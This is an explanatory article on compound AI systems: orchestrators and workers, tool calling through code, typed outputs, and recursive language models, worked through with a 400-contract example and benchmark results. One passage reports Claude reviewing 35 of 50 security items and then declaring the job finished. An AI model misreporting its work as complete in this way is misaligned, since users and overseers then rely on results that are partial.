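# AI systems built from code and language models that call one another: design, reliability and oversight

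## What are these systems, and what are they made of?

A compound AI system is software that handles a task through several interacting components instead of a single call to an AI model. The components can be language models, search tools, databases, calculators or ordinary programs, and pass their results to one another. The name comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on the Berkeley AI research blog by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024). One of its examples was ChatGPT, which by then could call a web browser, an image generator and a tool for running Python code.

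The term covers systems ranging from a chatbot that looks up a web page before it answers to a model that splits a large job into dozens of pieces and hands them to other copies of itself. In all of them, the result depends on how the components are connected as well as on the models. A component can do its own work correctly and still give a wrong result because another component supplied a wrong figure, and anyone looking for the mistake has to know which component called which.

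### Calls to models and tools

A language model takes in text and returns text, which it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes the probability of every candidate, and the program running the model picks one. That pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Developers can remove most of the chance by having the program always pick the most likely token, but a small change in the wording of the input can still change the output.

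A call is one round of text in and text out. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program around it must resend the instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents each time. All of this must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider in one call. Four hundred contracts of twenty pages each come to roughly four million words, more than most models accept at once.

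A model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. Developers get around this with tool calls. They list the available tools in the model's input, and when a tool would help, the model returns a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no request in it. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The number of tools ranged from zero to 37, but every agent that let the model choose its own actions had the same basic abilities: reading, searching, editing and running code.

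Models run code with a tool called a code interpreter. The model writes a short program, and the interpreter runs it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what the program can reach) and returns the output or error message. To add numbers, the model then only has to write the addition correctly, instead of predicting what the answer should look like.

A component can also be another model. An orchestrator is the component that splits a task, calls other components and combines what they return, and a worker is a model it calls to do one piece. Most orchestrators are general models working from written instructions, though some developers train one specially for the job. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses workers. The main model starts a worker with a message describing its job. The worker uses the same files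 but keeps a separate conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. The opening message, called the brief, is often all the worker learns about the wider task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends including in the brief the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the reply format, the criteria for success, and when the worker should stop and report that it is unsure.

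The call tree is a record of which component called which, with the orchestrator at the root and the calls that led to no further calls at the leaves. The trace is a fuller log that contains the text of every brief, call and result.

### One question about 400 contracts

Suppose a firm asks which of its 400 supplier contracts expire before March and contain a penalty clause, and what the total exposure is. A compound system might handle the question like this:

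1. The orchestrator, a strong general model, receives the question and a list of tools. It returns a plan: get the expiry date, any penalty clause and the largest possible penalty from each contract, keep the contracts that qualify, and add up the amounts. "Exposure" has several meanings, so the plan has to settle on one, in this case the most the firm could owe.
2. An ordinary program opens the 400 files, converts them to plain text and cuts the text into numbered clauses. It also counts the files, so a missing or unreadable one shows up.
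3. The program calls a small, cheap model once per contract, with the clauses and the same brief each time. This worker goes through the clauses and returns a short record: expiry date, penalty clause or none, maximum amount, currency, and the number of the clause behind each entry.
4. The orchestrator writes a few lines of Python. A currency service supplies the day's exchange rates, and the code interpreter filters the records and adds the amounts. Say it returns 23 contracts and €1.84 million.
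5. A program picks 40 of the 400 contracts at random, and a checker, here a second strong model, compares the original clauses with the records. It reports one disagreement: a contract renews automatically unless somebody cancels it, so the date in the record is not really its end.
6. The orchestrator returns the list and the total, and marks the disputed contract for a lawyer.

The run takes 400 calls to the small model, 40 to the checker and a few to the orchestrator. No call includes more than one contract's text. Someone who doubts the €1.84 million can trace the total to the 23 records and each record to a numbered clause. The run has two weaknesses. The firm doesn't see how the orchestrator defined "exposure" unless the answer mentions it, and nobody has compared the other 360 records with their contracts.

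In this example, an ordinary program makes the 400 calls. In a recursive language model, the model itself writes the program that calls further models on pieces of the input.

### Why build from parts: a short history

Most of the reasons for this design had already been published by May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company AI21 Labs, listed things that a language model could not do alone. It lacked current information, such as today's exchange rate, and private information, such as a firm's list of clients. It was also poor at arithmetic. GPT-3, then a leading model, got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of additions with three digits, 26% with four and 9% with five.

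MRKL (pronounced "miracle") consisted of a router and a set of modules. Some modules were language models, and others were calculators, currency converters or links to databases. The router sent each request to the module that suited it, or to a general language model if none did. For arithmetic, the language model only had to extract the numbers and the operation from the question and pass them to a calculator. After training only on one-digit problems, the system correctly answered every addition problem in the test, including those with nine-digit numbers.

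GPT-3's successors add far better, so the gap in accuracy has shrunk, but the finding about where the errors occurred still holds. Karpas and colleagues note that every remaining mistake came from passing the wrong numbers or the wrong operation to the calculator. The contracts run can fail in the same way. The interpreter will add 23 amounts correctly, but the total will be wrong if the small model has mistaken a monthly penalty for a yearly one.

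The next step was to have a language model call specialist models. In March 2023, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to direct models from Hugging Face, a public library where developers share models for narrow jobs such as detecting objects in photographs or turning text into speech. ChatGPT first broke the request into tasks and identified which ones needed the output of another. It then picked a model for each task from a shortlist, using the library's written descriptions. The system ran the chosen models, in parallel where it could, and ChatGPT wrote up the results. In one example, ChatGPT split a request (find a person's pose in a photograph, make a new picture in that pose, describe it aloud) into six tasks.

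Human raters tried the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as orchestrator, they passed 91% of the plans and 94% of the model choices but judged only 63% of the requests solved. With Vicuna, a smaller open model, as orchestrator, they judged 16% solved. These models are old, and the numbers would be much higher now, but the results show that each stage can do well when checked separately while more than a third of the requests still fail. Shen and colleagues also named drawbacks of the design. Several rounds of calls take time, descriptions of many models fill up the context window, and an orchestrator that strays from the expected format can crash the program around it.

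In February 2024 the Berkeley post presented the approach as a general trend. Its definition covers any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, including several calls to the same model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, requires at least one model plus components that handle data in ways the model did not learn. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components and *D* the design that connects them. Including *D* is useful because the same models and tools form a different system, with different failures, when they are connected differently.

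Zaharia and colleagues also argued that building a system can improve results more than spending more on training. In their illustration, a model solves 30% of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, but drawing many answers from the existing model and testing each one might reach 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 worked this way, generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem and filtering them. A system can also save money because it isn't limited to one model's price and quality. It can send easy pieces to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for the rest, as the contracts system does.

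Long inputs are another reason to split the work, and larger context windows have not removed it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 600 logs of an AI research agent that collected web addresses through searches and then opened some of them. The more addresses the context already held when a new one arrived, the less likely the agent was ever to use it. Among addresses that arrived when the agent had 6 to 12 chances left to open a page, the share used fell from 11.5% in a nearly empty context to 3.0% in one with more than 250 addresses. Splitting the work keeps each context short but, by the paper's calculation, also loses findings wherever a model has to summarise what the workers return. The contracts system avoids that loss where it combines its 400 records, because a program collects them in a table without a model summarising them.

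The last common reason is that developers can replace parts. They could add a module to a MRKL system and retrain only the router. In practice, replacing the language model can be harder. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents in real organisations. They found that teams develop their prompts and tests around the behaviour of one particular model. A newer and better model can then break a working system, so some teams keep an old one running alongside it.

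### How common they are in 2026

How common these systems are depends on how broadly they are defined. If any chatbot with web search counts, they are very common. Zaharia and colleagues report that even before 2024, 60% of the language model applications that the software company Databricks saw among businesses retrieved documents, and 30% chained several steps.

Systems that combine different models are less common, and there is less evidence on them. Pan and colleagues found more than one model in 59% of the deployed agents in their survey, but only 22 respondents answered that question. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share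 stayed at 22%. These figures cover every system that plans and carries out several steps, including a single model with a few tools.

Reports give different impressions of how widely multi-agent systems are used. Databricks' *State of AI Agents 2026* (2026) reports that their use grew by 327% in four months, but Databricks sells a platform for building them, and growth that fast usually starts from a small base. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but that only a small minority have them in meaningful production, and that multi-agent systems at scale are rarer still.

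Of the 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions that He examined, 7.8% started a worker, and no worker started another. But in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two Claude models started a worker in 96% and 99% of trials on questions about large codebases, while two Gemini models used a comparable tool in about 1% or fewer. The products allow far more than most people use. Claude Code, for example, permits workers three layers deep and, by default, twenty at a time. So the ordinary system in 2026 is a model with tools. Shallow trees with a worker or two are common for some tasks and some models, and deep trees are unusual.

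### Four kinds of component

The parts of such a system fall into four kinds, and they differ most in what a user can rely on.

**Procedural code** is the ordinary program that opens the files, makes the 400 calls and adds the amounts. It normally returns the same output given the same input and environment, and a loop over 400 files visits all of them. A developer can read the code, test it and sometimes prove it correct. When code fails, it tends to return an error that the system can at least detect, as 4.6% to 4.9% of tool calls did in He's logs. But it cannot handle wording that its programmer did not foresee, and it has no protection against a wrong number in the right format.

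A **general model** handles wording that the system's designers didn't foresee. It can turn a loosely phrased question into a plan, or recognise a penalty clause that never uses the word "penalty". It may be right nearly every time, but no particular answer is guaranteed to be correct. A wrong record looks just like a correct one, and a second run may give a different result.

A **specialised model** does one narrow job, often better or more cheaply than a general one. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used such models for speech and for chemistry. A developer can measure the error rate on test cases and expect about the same on similar inputs, but not on different ones. In the MRKL experiments, a model trained to extract arithmetic from questions with numbers in digits scored 100% on other questions with digits, but 16% when the numbers were written as words. A model trained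 on words scored 99% on digits. Neither result could safely have been assumed without testing, so a firm whose older contracts say "two hundred thousand euros" would need to test its model on amounts written in words.

A **verifier** accepts or rejects another component's output, and what it can guarantee depends on how it checks. A program can check that every record has a valid date, but not that the date matches the contract. A model acting as judge can compare the record with the contract clause, but its verdict is also a model output and can be wrong. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents relied on people to check results, 52% on models and 42% on fixed rules, and many combined these methods. All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge also had experts review the cases where the judge reported low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

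Random samples give a different sort of guarantee, which covers the whole batch rather than any one answer. If 27 of the 400 contract records were wrong, a sample of 40 would miss all of them about one time in twenty, so a clean sample makes an error rate much above 7% unlikely. It is far weaker evidence that there are no errors, because a single misread contract has only a one in ten chance of being in the sample, and that contract could be the one with the largest penalty.

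## Should written code or a model decide what is called next?

In the contracts example, a strong model made the plan, but an ordinary program went through the 400 files and called the small model once for each. Every compound system needs a rule for which component runs next and when the system stops, called its control flow. A programmer can write this rule in advance, a model can pick one call at a time, or a model can write a program that makes the calls. Many systems combine these. The evidence so far favours code for steps that somebody can specify in advance, and a model's choice for steps that depend on what the previous step found.

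### A programmer writes the steps

```
records = []
for file in contract_files:              # 400 files
    clauses = split_into_clauses(file)
    records.add(small_model(brief, clauses))
matches = records with expiry before 1 March and a penalty clause
total   = sum of the maximum penalties in matches, converted to euros
return matches, total
```

The loop calls the small model like any other function, and the model has no influence on which file comes next. Researchers call this kind of software a language-model program. A developer can test almost all of it before paying for any model calls, by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared records. These tests show whether the loop reaches every file, the filter handles 28 February and 1 March correctly, and the code converts the currencies. The developer also knows in advance that the program will make 400 calls, or at most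 1,200 if it retries a failed call up to twice.

The brief is harder to get right, and developers mostly write it by trial and error. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Stanford, automates part of that work. The developer declares a signature, which names the inputs and outputs of one step, such as "clauses → expiry date, penalty, currency", and DSPy turns it into a prompt. The developer also supplies example inputs and a metric, a function that scores the program's final output. An optimiser runs the whole program on the examples, keeps the runs that score well, and copies each step's inputs and outputs from those runs into the prompts as worked examples. Because the metric applies to the final output, the developer doesn't have to label the outputs of the steps in between. Later optimisers also have a model propose new wordings for the instructions, and test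 which combination of instructions and examples scores best.

In the original experiments, on maths word problems and on questions that need facts from several articles, tuned programs running on GPT-3.5 generally beat prompts with a few standard examples by over 25%. With Llama 2 13B, a small open model, the margin was over 65%. Tuning also helps when prompts fitted to one model break on the next, because a developer can run the optimiser again after changing models. But the optimiser improves only what the metric measures. If the metric checks only that each record contains an expiry date, the optimiser will favour prompts that always produce a date, even when the date is wrong.

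*Structured Prompt Language* (Gong, 2026) borrows another kind of advance check from databases. The developer writes each model call as a query with a token budget. Before any model runs, the EXPLAIN command lists how much of the budget each source of text will take up and estimates what the call will cost. In Gong's example, the plan allocates 5,720 of 8,000 tokens and estimates a cost of four cents.

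### A model picks each call in a loop

```
context = question + list of tools
repeat up to 1,000 times:
    reply = strong_model(context)
    if reply requests no tool: return reply
    result = run(requested tool)         # open a file, start a worker, add numbers
    context = context + reply + result
return "stopped at the limit"
```

This is the ordinary tool-calling loop, and its code contains nothing about contracts. Each reply from the model determines what is called next. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* recommends this loop for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will need or what obstacles will arise. It advises against using a single agent of this kind where every answer has to be perfect on the first attempt.

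The loop becomes an orchestrator-worker loop when one of the tools starts another model. The worker runs its own loop, and its last reply goes back to the orchestrator as a tool result. The orchestrator can accept it, send a follow-up, start another worker or answer the user. For example, it might give each of ten workers forty of the contracts. If the first worker reports that some contracts renew automatically, the orchestrator can add a question about renewal to the remaining briefs, whereas the fixed program would keep using the old brief.

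The model also decides when the work is finished, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes Claude dealing with 35 of the 50 items in a security review and then declaring the job done. It also describes constraints from the original request being lost when the system summarises a long conversation to make room. These are engineers' observations, with no figures for how often either problem occurs. For the contracts, a loop that ends after 280 files returns a list that looks complete, and the gap doesn't show unless a program counts the records.

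Long lists of tools also cause problems. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup in which 58 tools from five services took up about 55,000 tokens of context before the user had typed anything. The most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools had similar names. Anthropic then let the model search the list and load only the descriptions it needed. On internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

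### A model writes the program

```
program = strong_model(question + list of tools)
check that the program parses and uses only permitted tools
output = interpreter.run(program, at most 1,000 calls, at most 1 hour)
if output is an error: ask for a corrected program, at most 3 times
return strong_model(question + output)
```

For the contracts question, the model's program might be identical to the programmer's. But the model wrote it moments ago for this one question, and nobody has tested it.

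Claude Code has offered this arrangement, called dynamic workflows, since May 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude writes a JavaScript file that starts the workers, and a separate program runs the file in the background. The user can read the script before approving it, and can save it to run again later. Reading the clock or generating a random number inside the script causes an error, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. The documentation lists dozens to hundreds of workers per run, compared with a few per turn when Claude starts them one by one.

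OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a narrower version, in which the model writes JavaScript that runs in a new, isolated environment each time, without direct network access or a general file system. The program can affect the outside world only through the tools the developer has enabled. Recursive language models also run on programs that a model writes.

### How the three compare

| | Programmer's code | Model in a loop | Model-written program |
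|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer can test before the run | All the code, with prepared records in place of model answers | The tools and the limits, but not the order of calls | Syntax and permitted tools, plus the logic if somebody reads or tries the program |
| Largest number of calls | 400, or 1,200 with two retries each | The limit the developer sets | Often visible in the program, otherwise the limit the developer sets |
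| Whether the run must stop | Yes, if the list is finite and each call has a time limit | Only because of the limit | Only because of the limit, unless someone has checked every loop |
| Where intermediate data sits | Program variables | The model's context | Interpreter variables |
| A case nobody foresaw | An error, or a wrong record without one | The model can change course | An error the model can repair, or a wrong record without one |

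The limits in the table matter because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no general method can tell for every program whether it will stop. A person can see that a loop over 400 files ends, but models also write loops without a fixed length. One pattern Anthropic recommends keeps starting workers until a round brings no new findings, so it would never stop if a worker always found something new. A cap on calls, time or tokens guarantees an end, but possibly before the work is finished. The system therefore has to report that it reached the cap, or the user will mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

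Where the data is stored has a large effect on cost. A loop resends the whole context with every call. Suppose the orchestrator starts one worker per reply, and each worker returns a record of *r* tokens. After *n* calls, the context holds about *rn* tokens of records, and the model has processed about *rn*²/2 tokens of records in total. With 400 records of 100 tokens each, the total is about 8 million. If a program collected the same records and showed them to the model once, the model would process 40,000. Providers charge less for repeated text, and a model can request several tools in one reply, so the real difference is smaller, but it still grows with the length of the run.

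When data stays in variables, no model reads it, which saves tokens but risks missing something important. Suppose one contract folder also contains a letter extending the contract by a year. A model working in a loop would probably notice the letter when it opened the folder and could go back to correct the end date. A program that passes only the main file to the worker will record the old date without raising an error.

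Failed calls can disappear in the same way. In a Claude Code workflow, a worker that hits an unrecoverable error returns an empty value, and the sample script in Anthropic's documentation deletes empty values before it continues. Deleting them is convenient when the script is collecting ideas. In the contracts system, the same script would produce a total for perhaps 394 contracts with no sign that six were missing. One more line of code could catch this by comparing the number of records with the number of files.

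### When work should leave the model

The clearest early evidence for handing work to an interpreter came from arithmetic. *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to solve word problems. In one, Codex reasoned in words and did the sums itself. In the other, it wrote its reasoning as a short Python program, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. Both prompts included a few worked examples in the matching style.

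On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reasoning in words solved 65.6% and programs solved 72.0%. The researchers then replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, of up to seven digits. Reasoning in words fell to 23.1%, while programs still solved 61.2%. The problems needed the same reasoning, so most of the loss came from calculation. To separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it, the researchers also had Codex work out the results of its own programs without an interpreter. It solved only about 23% of the original problems.

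The gaps would be smaller with today's models, and PAL covered only problems that one program could solve in a single run. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), known as CodeAct, applied the idea to agents that use tools. Most agents write their tool requests in JSON, a text format made of named fields, with one tool per request. A CodeAct agent writes a piece of Python that can call several tools, keep their results in variables and loop over them. It then reads the output or error message and writes the next piece, so it still works in a loop, but each turn can do much more.

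Wang and colleagues tested 17 models with code, JSON and plain-text requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as up to 20% higher task success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that needed several tools. The gains came mostly in tasks that involved running calls in parallel or combining their results.

OpenAI now advises developers to use code for a stage where the control flow is predictable and the program can return less than it took in, for example by filtering, joining, ranking or removing duplicates. It recommends direct calls for a single lookup, a search in which each result should shape the next query, and any action that needs a person's approval. Direct calls are also safer when the final answer must keep its citations, because a program that condenses results can lose them. OpenAI's guide for developers using GPT-5.6 gives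 an example similar to the contracts one, in which an agent retrieves 100 filings and filters them by date without the model needing to read every intermediate result.

As a practical test, work belongs in the interpreter if somebody could write its rule down exactly. Examples are checking whether something "expires before 1 March", converting currencies and adding amounts. A model should decide whether "a reduction of 2% of the fee for each week of delay" counts as a penalty clause, because lawyers word such clauses in too many ways for a fixed rule.

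### What calling tools through code has changed

In late 2025 Anthropic added tool calling through code to its developer platform, drawing on earlier projects such as Code Mode from the internet company Cloudflare. In Anthropic's example, a model has to find which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls tools directly, it requests each person's expenses separately, and more than 2,000 expense lines enter its context. If it calls them through code, it writes one script that fetches all the expenses in parallel, adds up each person's spending and prints only the names of those over the limit. On complex research tasks, calling tools through code cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark.

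Anthropic's November 2025 post on running tools as code reports a much larger cut, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The figure comes from one example, in which an agent copies a meeting transcript from a document store into a customer database, and the post gives no measure of accuracy. The agent uses fewer tokens because it reads only the tool descriptions it needs and the transcript no longer passes through the model twice. The second change also removes a source of errors, since models can make mistakes when they copy long text from one call to the next.

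The biggest gain in accuracy has been in web search. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) tested models that write code to discard irrelevant search results before they enter the context. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, filtering raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 46.6%, and Opus 4.6's by 16.3 points, to 61.6%. Across this and a second benchmark, the models used 24% fewer input tokens. But writing the filtering code uses output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, and Opus 4.6 cost more to run with filtering than without it.

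Tests across more models give more mixed results. Patel and colleagues, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, compared JSON requests with code for 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark. Eleven models did as well or better with code. But the average for all 14 fell slightly, from 78.6% with JSON to 77.0% with code, because three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 20 and 27 points. Those three wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't run. The average for the other 11 rose from 78% to 82%.

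The advantage of code was clearest with many calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required request up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, its accuracy was still perfect at 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit with either method. Because its instructions are longer, code used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls, but it used fewer above that. The tools in these tests only returned the inputs they received, so Patel and colleagues measured whether models wrote the right calls, but not how well they handled real results.

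In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, used tools that did real work. They gave two models office tasks from two benchmarks: 174 in a simulated software company and 480 in banking, consulting and law. They compared direct calls to a fixed list of tools, programs that could call only those tools, and a shell, which lets the model run any command on the computer. Each cell below shows the average score and the tokens per task.

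| Benchmark and model | Direct calls | Programs using the same tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 44.9%, 945,000 | 52.9%, 406,000 | 69.4%, 264,000 |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3%, 465,000 | 45.1%, 242,000 | 67.1%, 377,000 |
| Professional work, Opus 4.8 | 41.1%, 397,000 | 40.1%, 337,000 | 48.5%, 215,000 |
| Professional work, GPT-5.5 | 39.8%, 328,000 | 37.8%, 256,000 | 44.6%, 176,000 |

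Programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens but improved the score in only one of the four comparisons. They also failed more often. On the software company benchmark, 65% of program runs reported success, against 93% of direct calls, possibly because a program has to handle every failure that occurs partway through. The shell had the best scores throughout. Part of its lead may come from gaps in the list of tools, since the software company benchmark had no list and the researchers had to build one. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a firm can isolate it, and programs with a fixed list of tools where security rules forbid arbitrary commands.

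So there is good evidence of token savings, at least for tasks with many calls or large results. Accuracy is likely to improve where code keeps a lot of irrelevant text away from the model, as in web search, but improvement elsewhere is doubtful.

### Typed outputs and what they let through

Whichever arrangement a developer chooses, code has to read what a model returns. A program can't add up "roughly two hundred thousand, depending on the delay". Developers therefore give each component a typed interface, a declaration of which fields it returns and what kind of value each may hold. The usual notation is JSON Schema. In simplified form, the one for the contract records might read:

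```
expiry_date:    date, or "not found"
penalty_clause: true or false
max_penalty:    number, zero or more
currency:       EUR, USD, GBP or SEK
source_clause:  whole number
```

A program checks every record against the schema. If a record fails, the program returns the error message to the model and asks again, up to a fixed number of times. Claude Code, for instance, gives a worker five attempts and then reports the last error to the script. Some providers also enforce the format while the model is writing, by excluding every token that would break it. OpenAI advises developers to define a clear failure result for cases where no valid answer exists. The schema's "not found" option is such a result. Without it, the record for a contract with no expiry date could pass the check only if the model made up a date, and each retry would make the model more likely to do so.

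A schema also leaves conventions unspecified. It can require a due date to be text without showing whether to write it as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". When Anthropic added a few sample calls to the tool descriptions, accuracy on complicated inputs rose from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

A format check can't tell whether a value is true. Suppose one of the 23 contracts caps the penalty at 1.1 million Swedish kronor, and the small model enters 1,100,000 with the currency EUR. The amount is a positive number, EUR is an allowed currency, and the clause number exists, so the record passes at the first attempt. The interpreter then adds €1.1 million instead of €100,000 (at eleven kronor to the euro) and reports a total of €1.84 million instead of €0.84 million. Storing euros and kronor as different types, so that the program can't add them without converting, wouldn't catch the error either,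 because the model attached the wrong label before the program received the number.

Generated code can go wrong in the same way even when every input is correct. The script in Anthropic's travel example adds up a person's expense lines and compares the total with the travel limit. That works as long as the tool returns only flights, hotels and meals. If it also returned a laptop, the script would count it as travel spending and, without an error, print a correctly formatted list that included the wrong people.

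A stricter interface can catch some of these mistakes. The schema could require the worker to copy the exact words that state the amount, such as "SEK 1,100,000", into a separate field. A program could then check that those words appear in the clause and that their currency matches the label. This would catch the krona error, but it would miss a monthly penalty recorded as a yearly one unless the developer had anticipated that error too and added a field for the period.

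## How can a model write a program that calls other models?

A recursive language model works on its input through code instead of reading it directly. The input sits in a code interpreter as a variable, and the model writes programs that split it and pass the pieces to other models. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced the design at MIT in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) and extended their tests in a 2026 revision. Like any language model, the system takes in text and returns text, so a program can call it wherever it could call a plain model, including from inside another recursive language model.

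### The algorithm

Suppose a user sends the text of all 400 contracts, about four million words, as a single input with the question at the top.

1. A program starts a Python interpreter and stores the whole input in a variable. It also adds a function, here `ask`, that sends text to a model and returns the reply.
2. The root model, which is the orchestrator, receives a short description of the variable: its length, its opening characters and how to read the rest.
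3. The root writes code, and the interpreter runs it.
4. If the code prints anything, only the beginning of the printed text and its length go into the root's context. The full results stay in variables.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable named `Final`. The program returns whatever that variable contains.

For the contracts, the root might first print a few samples to find out where one contract ends and the next begins. Its next two programs could be:

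```
contracts = split_at_headings(input_text)
records = []
for c in contracts:
    records.append(ask(brief + c))       # one worker call per contract
print(records[0:3])
```

```
matches = records with expiry before 1 March and a penalty clause
Final = report(matches, total_in_euros(matches))
```

The workers together process more than five million tokens, while the root's context grows by only a few hundred tokens per turn. The root can still fill its context window eventually. If the window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the root has about *K*/*c* turns. For example, a window of 272,000 tokens allows about 54 turns if each adds 5,000 tokens, though the root can start any number of calls in a single turn.

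Zhang and colleagues point to three differences between a recursive language model and an ordinary agent that can run code and call workers. First, the ordinary agent starts with the user's full input in its context, so it has to shorten any input that doesn't fit. Second, it writes its final answer token by token, which limits the answer's length, whereas a recursive language model can return a variable that its code has filled. In one run, that variable held 10,731 pairs of user numbers. Third, the ordinary agent has to write out each worker call as a separate request. In a recursive language model, code inside the interpreter can make the calls in a loop, so a few lines can start one call per contract, or one for each of the 79,800 possible pairs of contracts.

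### What the experiments found

The main experiments used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. There were four tasks:

- **Code:** 50 multiple-choice questions about large collections of source code.
- **Documents:** 150 questions, each needing facts from several of 1,000 documents.
- **Counting:** 50 questions about a list of thousands of short trivia questions. The system has to work out whether each one asks for a person, a place, a number and so on, and then compare the totals.
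- **Pairs:** 20 queries on a similar list, each asking for every pair of users whose trivia questions meet some condition.

Depth 0 in the table means the root can write code but cannot call a model. At depth 1 its code can call plain models, and at depth 2 it can also call models that have their own interpreter and can make further calls. Each cell gives the score out of 100 and, where reported, the average cost per task.

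| Method | Code | Documents | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0, $0.13 | 0.0 | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| CodeAct agent with worker calls | 24.0, $0.06 | 0.0 | 40.0, $0.85 | 28.4, $1.11 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
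| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.55 | 56.5, $1.10 | 65.5, $0.33 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its context window, and some of the code inputs didn't fit either. The counting and pairs tasks are a fairer comparison because those inputs did fit. On pairs, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1, compared with 58.0 for the recursive model at depth 1.

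Much of the gain comes from keeping the input out of the context. OpenCode, an ordinary open-source coding agent, scored 18 on code and zero on documents when the input was in its prompt. Moving the input to a file raised those scores to 64 and 94, slightly higher than the recursive model's at depth 1.

Worker calls matter more when every line needs a judgement. Code can't reliably tell whether "What is a tonne?" asks for a definition or a number, so at depth 0 the root had to rely on keywords. It scored 36.0 on counting, less than GPT-5 alone, and 43.9 on pairs. With worker calls, the scores rose to 56.0 and 58.0. The CodeAct agent could also call workers, but its input was in the context instead of a variable, and it scored 28.4 on pairs.

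Zhang and colleagues also report a median advantage of 13% over Claude Code. That comparison used Claude Opus 4.1 inside Claude Code and GPT-5 inside the recursive model, so some of the advantage may come from the difference between those two underlying models.

Telling a model to split a problem does not work as well as giving it an interpreter. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of a set of long reasoning problems by itself. When the researchers added advice on how to break the problems down, it solved 28.6%, although its score on the maths problems rose from 26% to 37%.

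A little training helps a small model use the method. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the root model's turns from about 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder, a much larger open model. Qwen3-8B's scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%, even though the training runs came from tasks unrelated to those in the tests.

### Where it goes wrong

Plain GPT-5 did slightly better than the recursive version on short inputs, and the recursive version was consistently ahead only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. The cost of recursive runs also varied a lot. The median run was cheaper than the median GPT-5 call, but a few runs cost far more than any single GPT-5 call. On the counting task at depth 2, recursive runs cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

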